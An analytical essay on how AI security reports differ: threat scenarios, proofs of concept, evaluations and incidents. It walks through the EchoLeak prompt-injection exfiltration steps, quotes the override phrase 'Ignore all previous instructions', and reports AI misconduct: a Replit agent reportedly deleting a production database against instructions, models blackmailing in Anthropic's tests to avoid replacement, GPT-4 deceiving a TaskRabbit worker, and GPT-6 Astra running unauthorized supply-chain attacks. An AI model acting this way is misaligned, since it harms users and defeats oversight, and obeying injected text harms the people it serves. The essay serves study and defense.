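# Hypothetical Threats and Documented Incidents in AI Security Reporting

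## What separates a threat scenario from a documented incident?

AI security reporting is the public record of attacks on AI systems, attacks carried out with them, and damage they do with no attacker involved. Journalists, academics, security companies, AI developers and government bodies contribute to it. Some of their claims concern what an attacker could do or what worked in a test, while others concern what a criminal tried or harm that a person or company suffered. Writers use the same words for all of these, mainly "threat", "attack" and "incident", so readers can rarely tell from the word alone which kind of claim they are reading.

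EchoLeak is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's Office programs. Researchers at the company Aim Security built it in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes it step by step. The attacker sends an employee an email worded like an ordinary business request to a person, so it gets past the classifier that Microsoft uses to catch instructions aimed at Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email as background material and follows the instructions in it, which security researchers call prompt injection. The instructions tell Copilot to write confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program fetches the image automatically, without the employee clicking on anything, and the request carries the details out. A browser rule against unknown domains would have blocked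 that request, so the researchers routed it through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allowed.

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. The public learned of it on June 11, when Microsoft also said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack. Reddy and Gujral credit the private disclosure with preventing harm. They also call EchoLeak an "incident" and, in their subtitle, the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. "Real-world" fits the target, which was a product in daily use, but Aim Security's researchers are the only people known to have exploited the flaw.

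The other event involved a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a user's behalf. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database, the kind a running service depends on. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) reports that the agent did this during a code freeze and despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The registry lists both events but codes only the Replit deletion as harm to a real party.

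### The basic terms

Eight terms cover most of what security reports claim.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A description of how an attack or failure could unfold, with no claim that it has | A criminal emails a company, and the company's AI assistant sends back the payroll |
| Threat model | The stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can afford | An outsider wants internal files and can email an employee, but cannot query Copilot |
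| Vulnerability | A weakness in a system that someone could use to cause harm, whether or not anyone has | Copilot's filter removed ordinary web links from answers but missed links in another notation |
| Proof of concept | A working demonstration that an attack succeeds under stated conditions | The email that Aim Security built in January 2025 |
| Evaluation result | The outcome of a planned test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, usually in a constructed setting | The share of 1,054 constructed cases in which an agent obeys an attacker's instruction |
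| Attempt in the wild | Use of an attack on a real target by someone other than researchers or testers, whether or not it works | Phishing sites with altered brand logos, which a commercial detector caught |
| Near miss | An event that could have led to harm but did not | An agent issues a command to delete a live database, and a missing permission blocks it |
| Incident | An event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to actual harm | The Replit deletion |

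A threat scenario is much easier to check when its author supplies a threat model. Reddy and Gujral assume that the employee has Copilot enabled and uses it at least occasionally, that Copilot can read whatever the employee can read, and that the email gets through the spam filter. The attack fails if any of these assumptions is false. Readers also confuse proofs of concept with evaluations, since both are tests. A proof of concept needs to succeed only once to show that an attack is possible, whereas an evaluation runs a model through a planned set of cases and measures its performance. The 1,054 cases in the table come from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which every case places an attacker's instruction in the data that a tool returns to the agent.

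### The OECD's line between hazard and incident

The best-known attempt to standardize the vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions, which draw on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. Experts and officials deliberated for over 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's own account of the work.

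An AI incident, in this scheme, is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Four kinds of harm count:

- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
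- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same definition with one change: the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

A threat scenario differs from a documented incident in that its harm is potential rather than actual. Potential harm is a risk, which Perset and Aranda treat as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. In their example, the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant is greater if many people live nearby. That can be true even of a plant where nothing has ever gone wrong. Actual harm is a risk that has materialized, and someone has to identify a consequence to establish it.

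The paper counts financial and reputational harm to an organization as harm to property, so an event can be an incident even if nobody is physically hurt. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, such as when criminals use an AI system to attack others. The definition also covers harm that occurs during development, before a product is released. The paper classifies near misses as hazards.

Under these definitions, the Replit deletion is an incident if it happened as reported, and EchoLeak was a hazard. But the hazard category is broad. It includes an unrepaired flaw, a criminal's failed attack and an agent's narrowly averted blunder, and Perset and Aranda add AI-related risks in general, so far as these could lead to incidents. The definition does not set a probability for "plausibly". A reader who learns that something is an AI hazard therefore knows that it could do harm, but knows very little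 about whether anything has happened yet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) makes finer distinctions. Its seven-dimension framework for comparing reporting systems separates the type of incident from the degree to which the risk has materialized.

### Exercises and incidents in MITRE ATLAS

Security professionals have a separate convention. MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, runs ATLAS, a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. The data file for *ATLAS* (2026) classifies case studies as either "Exercise" or "Incident".

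One case that MITRE classifies as an Exercise closely resembles EchoLeak. In August 2024, researchers from the security company Zenity sent an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot give the attacker's bank details to a user who was looking up where to wire a payment. By contrast, MITRE classifies as an Incident a case in which the security company Sysdig discovered that criminals had used stolen credentials to run language models on other people's cloud accounts. The figure in that entry of up to $46,000 a day for a single model is Sysdig's worst-case estimate, not a total of actual losses.

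People who retell the case studies sometimes leave out the label. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a glossary page, presents them as "real-world case studies that adversaries use". But the example at the top of the page is an attack by Microsoft's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weak points) on an internal Microsoft model.

The OECD reserves "incident" for events that caused harm, but MITRE's ATLAS applied the label in the following two cases because of who acted, regardless of harm. The first involved phishing sites whose makers had altered brand logos to fool a commercial detection system. The altered logos fooled the component that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but the rest of the system flagged the sites. The attackers were real, but their attack failed, so the OECD would class it as a hazard unless somebody was harmed some other way. The second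 is ProKYC, a tool for defeating identity checks at financial services. Criminals can buy the tool, but the ATLAS entry only describes how a criminal could use it and identifies no defrauded customer.

### Why the terms do not form a ladder

AI security reports could be ordered from scenario to vulnerability, proof of concept, attempt in the wild, and finally incident. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a similar scale for techniques, with three levels of "technique maturity". A technique is Feasible if it has worked in research, Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and Realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Cunningham (2026), who manages research at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, lists a filter for these levels among ATLAS's later additions.

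The order of MITRE's levels makes sense for techniques, because each level adds evidence that the method works outside the laboratory, but it does not apply to events. MITRE rates the gathering of publicly available models and datasets as Realized, though this does not necessarily harm anyone by itself. A technique can also be rated Realized because one criminal used it against one company, while a report that uses the same technique against a different product describes only a test.

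Events do not always follow the order of the rungs. The phishing sites were an attack in the wild that got caught. Tests can affect people who never agreed to take part. A researcher who goes by threlfall_hax set up accounts in the names of real organizations on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Employees who thought the accounts were genuine asked to join, which gave the researcher full access to any models they uploaded. MITRE labels this an Exercise. Kumar and colleagues list a research demonstration in which the attacker's code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. In 2026, tests of AI models led to break-ins at real organizations. The Replit deletion skipped the lower rungs because, as reported, it involved no attacker and so no attempt that had to succeed first.

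### Four questions for any report

The ladder fails because it combines several independent facts into one ranking. Four questions separate them: did anything happen, did it harm a real person or organization, what part did AI play, and who has verified it?

In the EchoLeak case, researchers demonstrated a working attack on a product that companies were using, and the manufacturer changed the product in response. The technique was not entirely new, as *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. ATLAS lists an Exercise from November 2023 in which a researcher got Google's Bard chatbot to leak conversations through the address of an image, using a Google-owned domain to get past the browser rule. In the Replit case, the reported event is a deletion in July 2025. A threat scenario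 reports no such event and has no date or affected system.

EchoLeak and the Replit case differ in whether anyone was harmed. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported Microsoft's assurance that no bad actors had reached sensitive user data through EchoLeak. Microsoft did have to fix the vulnerability, but if repair work counted as harm, every vulnerability that a company fixes would be an incident and the distinction would be useless. The Replit agent reportedly destroyed data that belonged to a running service, which harmed the data's owner. Other cases are harder to classify. MITRE describes researchers who noticed that chatbots kept recommending a software package that did not exist, uploaded an empty package under that name, and counted more than 30,000 downloads. Kumar and colleagues code what appears to be the same test as realized harm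 because of the downloads and the package's use in company code, though a stricter reader could object that an empty package harmed no one.

AI played a central part in both events, but in different ways. Copilot chose the confidential material and wrote it into the address. The leak also required an employee to ask Copilot something first, and it relied on two ordinary weaknesses of web software, automatic image loading and an overly broad list of trusted domains. Kumar and colleagues describe the Replit agent as issuing several consequential commands, without approval for each one, during a task the user had given it. In the ATLAS case of stolen cloud accounts, by contrast, the AI models were what the thieves wanted, and the models' own behavior did not cause the incident.

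Each claim about an incident needs separate verification. The claim that the EchoLeak flaw existed is about as well supported as such claims get, because Aim Security, which found it, and Microsoft, which makes the affected product, agree on it, and a manufacturer has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that Microsoft confirmed the flaw, listed it in the public register of software flaws (CVE-2025-32711) and rated it critical. Reddy and Gujral add analysis but no independent test, since they take the steps of the attack from Aim Security's publication. The claim that nobody exploited the flaw is weaker because it comes from Microsoft, which has an interest in the answer, although Microsoft was also well placed to check, since the stolen data would have passed through one of its own services. The security vendor Aviatrix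 nonetheless lists the flaw as "exploited in the wild", but this is a bare status line, without the kind of evidence that could outweigh Microsoft's statement, such as a named victim or a dated attack.

Kumar and colleagues justifiably use the word "reportedly" when they describe the Replit deletion. They add a record to their registry when they can link it to a source and a supporting quotation, but they warn that a quotation proves only that the source made the claim. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents. A statement from Replit or the database's owner would be better evidence of the deletion than a registry entry.

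## What does a published attack demonstration prove?

A proof of concept is evidence that an attack works under the conditions tested. Failures under other conditions do not refute this, and the demonstration can be reason enough for a repair, as it was with EchoLeak. But a single success does not show how often the attack would work on other systems or whether any criminal would use it.

### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

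Philosophers of science similarly distinguish how-actually explanations, which describe the process that produced an event, from how-possibly explanations, which describe a process that could have produced it. William Dray introduced the idea in the 1950s in response to Carl Hempel, whose model of explanation required showing that the event had to occur.

In *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, Bokulich (2014) applies the distinction to computer simulations. Tiger bush is vegetation that grows in stripes on dry land, and an idealized simulation can produce very similar patterns. The simulated process may still not be the one that made the real stripes, because a different process could produce the same pattern. Bokulich notes that philosophers agree surprisingly little on where to draw the line between the two kinds of explanation.

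Suppose a company's confidential files turn up online, and its employees use an AI assistant. A published attack on that assistant shows one way the files could have leaked, but someone could also have used a stolen password. To show that the attack caused the leak, investigators would have to find traces of it, such as the hostile email and the outgoing request that carried the data.

Demonstrations also differ in how much they explain. *How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible, and treats the explanation as the greater achievement. A screen recording of a chatbot giving away a secret would show only that the leak can happen. Reddy and Gujral's account of EchoLeak explains step by step how the leak happens, so a defender can see which steps to block.

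Philosophers disagree about whether a how-possibly explanation is complete. Pearson (2018) describes David Resnik's view that such explanations are inherently incomplete, though useful for setting a research agenda, and defends a version of Dray's opposing view. In security, whether a demonstration is complete depends on the question. A working attack is enough to show that someone can attack a product in a certain way, so the manufacturer can start on a repair without further evidence, but it isn't enough to show whether criminals do attack the product that way.

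A demonstration that an attack is possible is also more informative when readers know the limits of that possibility. *Elucidating and embedding* (2025) distinguishes explanations that specify a possible process from those that place their subject within a set of suitably constrained possibilities. A proof of concept specifies a possible process. The threat model supplies constraints, and readers can check each one against real-world conditions.

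### The assumptions behind one attack

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) is a useful paper to check in this way because it targets a system in production use and discusses what real attackers do. The attack alters the input to a machine-learning model so that the model misjudges it. It chooses what to alter using gradients, which measure how much the model's output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. At every step, the attack uses the gradient to find promising positions and values, tries candidate changes, and keeps the best.

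Computing a gradient requires knowing the model's internal parameters. Outside the laboratory, an attacker who uses gradients therefore needs a copy of the model, or a substitute similar enough that an attack built on it also fools the original. The paper considers an attacker who has neither and instead makes random changes, keeping whichever works best.

An attacker using random search still has to see how the model responds to each attempt, and many deployed systems give outsiders no such feedback. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises this objection about network intrusion detectors, which watch traffic for signs of a break-in and are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. The paper adds that the features these detectors measure are highly correlated and constrained, so an attacker cannot set each one freely. Malware authors have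 a similar problem, because a file that evades the detector is useless if the changes that disguise it also stop it from running.

The amount of searching an attack requires also matters. In the malware experiments, trying more candidates at each step raised the success rate, but the gains shrank after a point. An attacker without access to the model's gradients would have to search less efficiently. That may not matter to a criminal who can test candidates easily, but it could stop one who risks discovery with every attempt.

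An attacker also needs a motive. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that their authors or others had called "real-world", most of them from MITRE's ATLAS. One of its categories covers attacks that would not achieve a realistic attacker's goals even if they worked, so there is no reason to carry them out. The motive for evading a malware detector is clearer than for most attacks, since the file may then reach a victim. But a criminal who has an easier way to deliver malware will probably use that instead.

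An attacker must meet all five conditions: knowledge, feedback, workable changes, affordable cost and motive. If half of would-be attackers met each one, independently of the others, only about 3% would meet all five. The true figure is unknown, and the conditions are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker skilled enough to obtain the model can probably afford the computation too.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

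At a research seminar in July 2022, attendees from industry kept objecting that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) developed the objection into a position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They argued that actual attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to the defenses academics propose.

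Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, and found no incident that stemmed from gradient computations or from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector returned uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers found decades-old evasion techniques in a small subset of the rest.

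The second case study was Facebook's spam detection, which combined several layers of machine-learning and conventional methods. A spammer had to get past every layer to succeed, and the first layers were meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on sending many queries. The final verdict also took time, which makes it harder to learn from trial and error. An academic attack on one isolated model would have left most of this system unaffected.

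The third case study concerned the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. Attack research usually measures effort by counting queries, which leaves out the time that skilled people spend. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defenses against them, among 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human labor.

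The evidence is good on what attackers were doing in 2022, but weaker for ruling out other methods. The phishing pages came from a set that the detector was unsure about, so a page that fooled it completely would not have been included. Incident databases also can't include evasions that nobody noticed. In the slides for the paper, the answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)", which is more cautious than the paper's title.

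Some of the same researchers later studied how users respond to phishing pages that evade detectors, in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023). A demonstration that stops at the detector omits this part of the attack. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence that attackers had used gradients in a real intrusion. However, it cites Apruzzese and co-authors rather than a new search, so it is poor evidence that nothing had changed.

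### How many published software flaws attackers exploit

Ordinary software security has better records. Researchers and manufacturers list flaws in a public register, where each one receives a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of those that attackers are known to have exploited. According to *threatbook*, a personal dashboard (7h3ram, 2026), the register held 347,296 flaws on April 30, 2026, and CISA's catalog held 1,585, or 0.46%. By August, CISA's catalog had 1,726 entries, according to GCVE, a site that compares such catalogs.

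CISA's catalog omits 94% of the flaws with evidence of exploitation, according to Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9*. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public model that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw in the next 30 days, draws on broader data. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the data used to build its third version. Between July 2016 and December 2022, sensors and decoy computers around the world detected exploitation attempts against 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%. The share later held steady at about 6%, according to Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits*, which summarizes a July 2024 study.

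The most recent figures come from VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in those months. The ratio had peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and fell because publication grew much faster than exploitation. The number of published flaws rose 45% from the previous half-year, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10%. Attackers have not yet had time to turn to many of the newly published flaws, so the ratio may understate the share they will eventually exploit.

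The flaws newly exploited in a given year also include many that were published years earlier. Aviatrix's *Anatomy of the KEV Catalog* divides the 1,612 entries that CISA added from 2021 to 2026 by the 200,630 flaws published in the same period, and calls the result, 0.8%, a weaponization rate. But in GCVE's data, a quarter of CISA's entries were listed at least 1,364 days after publication. Some of the 1,612 flaws were therefore published before 2021 and do not belong in the calculation.

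For 1,000 published flaws, the three main measures give very different numbers:

| Measure | Share | Out of 1,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| In CISA's catalog, April 2026 (7h3ram) | 0.46% | about 5 |
| Newly exploited flaws relative to newly published ones, first half of 2026 (Garrity) | 1.4% | 14 |
| Exploitation attempts detected, 2016–2022 (Jacobs and colleagues) | 6.4% | 64 |

The best estimate of how many flaws attackers will ever try to exploit is about 64, because the sensors have the widest coverage and the longest record. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all exploited flaws never appear in more than 0.02% of organizations, and that fewer than 5% reach more than one in ten. Of the 64, about 32 would therefore be seen in at most one organization in 5,000, and about three would reach a tenth of organizations. The sensors detect attempts, so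 the number of flaws that led to harm would be lower. But the sensors mostly recognize attacks by known patterns, so they miss some.

Jacobs and colleagues found public exploit code for 24,133 flaws, or about 126 in every 1,000. That is nearly twice the number of flaws with detected exploitation, so even if every exploited flaw had public code, attackers would have used only about half of the flaws with a published working attack. The true share could be higher, because some older flaws may have been exploited before the sensor data begin.

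These rates may not carry over to AI. CISA's catalog lists only flaws with a CVE identifier, according to runZero's *KEVology*, and an identifier suits a defect in a particular product. EchoLeak received one, but prompt injection is a weakness shared by many AI products, because they mix their developers' instructions with outside text and can't reliably separate the two. A demonstration against one product may therefore reveal something about hundreds. Injected instructions can also be worded in endless ways, so pattern-based sensors have trouble detecting them. Both points suggest that the software rate is too low for AI. But many academic attacks target models that nobody uses in a product, and for those the software rate is probably too high.

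Garrity's count of 28 exploited flaws in AI products does not give the missing rate, because it has no denominator and includes conventional flaws that let intruders run their own code on a server. He also reports that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers discovered with the help of AI. Those flaws were grouped by how they were found, and many were in ordinary software such as Windows.

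### Prompt injection, from demonstration to use

Prompt injection shows that an early lack of real cases can be misleading. The demonstration against Google's Bard in MITRE's catalog dates from November 2023. Real uses had appeared by July 2025, when scientists were reportedly hiding instructions in their papers to win favorable reviews from AI systems. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists this case among the low-impact uses that preceded more serious ones.

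In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fabricated customer comments. The page contained hidden instructions for any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. Unit 42 calls this the first reported malicious case of its kind. The first reported manipulation came about 20 months after the Bard demonstration, and the scam page came just over two years after it. The lag would be longer if measured from an earlier demonstration.

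The attempt is well confirmed, because the researchers found the instructions on a live scam page, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a deployed ad checker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler has since documented, one of them a payment scam posing as software documentation. The attackers had pushed their pages up the search results so that AI agents would be more likely to find them.

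The threat model helps explain why prompt injection went from published demonstration to documented incident while gradient attacks, as far as anyone has shown, have not. The scammer didn't need to know the model's parameters and needed no access beyond the ability to publish a web page. Writing the instructions cost almost nothing, and an approved advertisement could bring in money.

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common the practice had become. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 telltale phrases, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Site operators had placed 81% of them. In these and a further set from other sources, many of the instructions were meant to protect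 content or expose bots rather than to cheat anyone. The methods were simple, as Apruzzese and co-authors would have predicted. 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, and the most common began with "Ignore all previous instructions".

The instructions rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized pages containing injections. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. These trials were also a controlled test, and the models only wrote summaries. An agent that can spend money or run commands could do far more damage by complying, and an attacker who pays almost nothing per attempt can tolerate a low success rate.

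Google also scanned web archives and found mainly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no starting number, so the increase could be small in absolute terms. Google found few attempts at data theft and no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Both scans relied on known phrases and covered only public pages, so neither would have found an attack like EchoLeak, which arrives by private email.

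## What does a test of an AI model's dangerous behavior prove?

A proof of concept such as EchoLeak shows what an attacker can do to an AI product. Developers and government institutes also test whether the models themselves could, for example, break into a network or would act against their instructions. These evaluations can support three claims, from weakest to strongest: that the model can do the dangerous thing, that it tends to do so in settings like the test, and that it will do so in ordinary use.

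*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability, the ability to do something, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. A model can have either without the other. It might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing which commands would work, or be able to deceive people but do so only when told to.

One genuine success is enough to show capability, as with a proof of concept. The testers may order the model to attack, give it tools and switch off its safeguards, since they only want to know whether it can do the task. But they have to check that the success was real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says it reads the transcripts of its capability tests because a model that cheats can appear more capable than it is.

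Showing that a model has a propensity for dangerous behavior takes more evidence than showing that it is capable of it. The model has to act without being told to, and testers have to count how often it does so over many runs and compare those runs with others that lack the suspected cause. A claim about ordinary use also depends on how often the situation arises, whether the model behaves the same way when the setting is real, and how often safeguards stop it. A test in a constructed setting can't measure how often the situation arises, and it usually provides little evidence about the other two.

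### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a capability test on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI told each model to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

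Three complete attacks in ten attempts prove that the model can take over this network, but they don't establish precisely how often it would succeed. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Mythos Preview later solved the same cyber range in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but chance alone could explain the difference.

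Failures are harder to interpret than successes. Mythos Preview at first could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the part of the simulation that involved ordinary office computers. In a later round of testing, it completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Scores on The Last Ones were still rising when the token budget ran out, so a larger budget would probably have produced more successes.

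The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company network. The model starts with access to the network, no security staff respond to the attack, the range lacks common defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

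AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the range's protections, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software that monitors each computer for malicious activity. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

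Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Skeptics can no longer object that these two models succeed only against networks with hardly any protection.

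Zero Energy also had no security team, human or automated, to respond to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation, and had disabled the models' own safeguards. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login credentials. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Many real organizations run old systems that Zero Energy left out.

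A criminal who wanted to use this capability would still have to get past the safeguards on the public model or obtain a version without them, get into the network, and finish before the defenders noticed. The criminal would need less skill, though, because a capable model supplies it for a few hundred dollars of computing.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment", published in June 2025, tests propensity. The researchers gave 16 models a goal to pursue as AI assistants in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model reads in an email that an employee is having an affair with a colleague. The employee may interfere with the model's goal, and the model could threaten to expose the affair, though nobody tells it to.

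Leading models blackmailed an employee in 65% to 96% of runs when the scenario combined a goal conflict with a threat to the model's continued operation, according to VentureBeat. In other scenarios, models leaked defense blueprints or took actions that could have led to a death. Fortune (2025) reported that the same models normally refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers argued that the similar results across companies' models pointed to a general risk of AI agents rather than a quirk of one company's methods.

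The rates are good evidence for that limited conclusion. If only one company's models had blackmailed the employee, the cause could have been something in that company's training. But the researchers built the scenario to leave the model few other ways of meeting its goal, as Anthropic itself emphasized. Summerfield and colleagues point out that Anthropic's supplementary materials acknowledge both this and the strong pressure the story put on the model. The 96% is therefore the rate of blackmail when the model had almost no other way to succeed. An AI office assistant whose manager wants to replace it will usually have no compromising email to read, and could usually respond in some other way.

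A useful follow-up would change one feature of the scenario at a time, such as letting the model appeal to another manager. If the rate of dangerous behavior then fell sharply, the result would mainly apply to models with no other option. If the rate stayed high, the behavior would also be a concern in far more ordinary situations.

### Are such tests contrived?

Summerfield and colleagues make the fullest case against this kind of research. They criticize research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They worked at AISI, the institute that ran the network tests, and they say they take the risks seriously and want better evidence of them.

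Summerfield and colleagues compare tests of dangerous behavior in AI models with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many people took this as evidence that she could build new phrases. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every sign made by his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that researchers who write elaborate scenarios for AI models can prompt bad behavior in a similar way.

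In one example, GPT-4 reportedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep bots out, and pretended to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model could not. The full transcript is not public, so outsiders cannot check what other hints the model received.

Critics also complain that some studies lack comparisons. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did, as one would expect of any model that follows instructions. A frightening story can also make an ordinary result look sinister. If a model is told both to finish a task and to shut down, and it sometimes finishes the task, researchers may report that it resists being shut down. Summerfield and colleagues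 suggest testing the same kind of conflict by telling a model to recommend one dessert, letting it learn that another is better, and seeing whether it wavers. They would expect similar wavering, which would not alarm anyone.

They also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply that a model has settled beliefs and desires. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not shown that he would hurt anyone offstage, and a model that makes threats in a test may likewise be playing a role. But if an agent has access to real email, a threatening message it sends does harm even if the model is playing a role.

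Summerfield and colleagues respond to several likely objections. One is that a single example is enough to identify a worst case. They answer that without repetition nobody can tell a tendency from an accident, much as one bad line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats. This is right about tendencies, but researchers who claim only that a behavior is possible don't need repetition. Another objection is that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve quickly. Summerfield and colleagues concede this and accept that researchers may sometimes have to publish before they have run every comparison. They are less willing to accept catastrophic stakes as a reason for weaker evidence, since researchers who let the stakes influence their reading of the data are likely to find what they fear.

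The criticism that the blackmail study relies on anecdotes is weak, because Anthropic counted outcomes and tested many models. The criticism that its scenario is contrived is much stronger, because the study gives almost no information about how often such a situation would arise or what a model would do with better options. Yet a contrived test can still expose a real weakness. Engineers load a bridge beyond what it will normally carry to learn how it fails, and they do not report the result as the share of bridges that collapse.

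### Attacks outside the permitted scope

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 addresses several of these criticisms. It concerned software supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into a program or component that other people will install. AISI based the test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, so the researchers did not have to invent the behavior. They gave the model a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Everything was simulated. When the model ran a command, another language model wrote the computer's response.

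GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. The classifiers that normally block such activity were off. That is reasonable for measuring the model's own tendencies, but the 29.2% rate does not apply to the product customers use.

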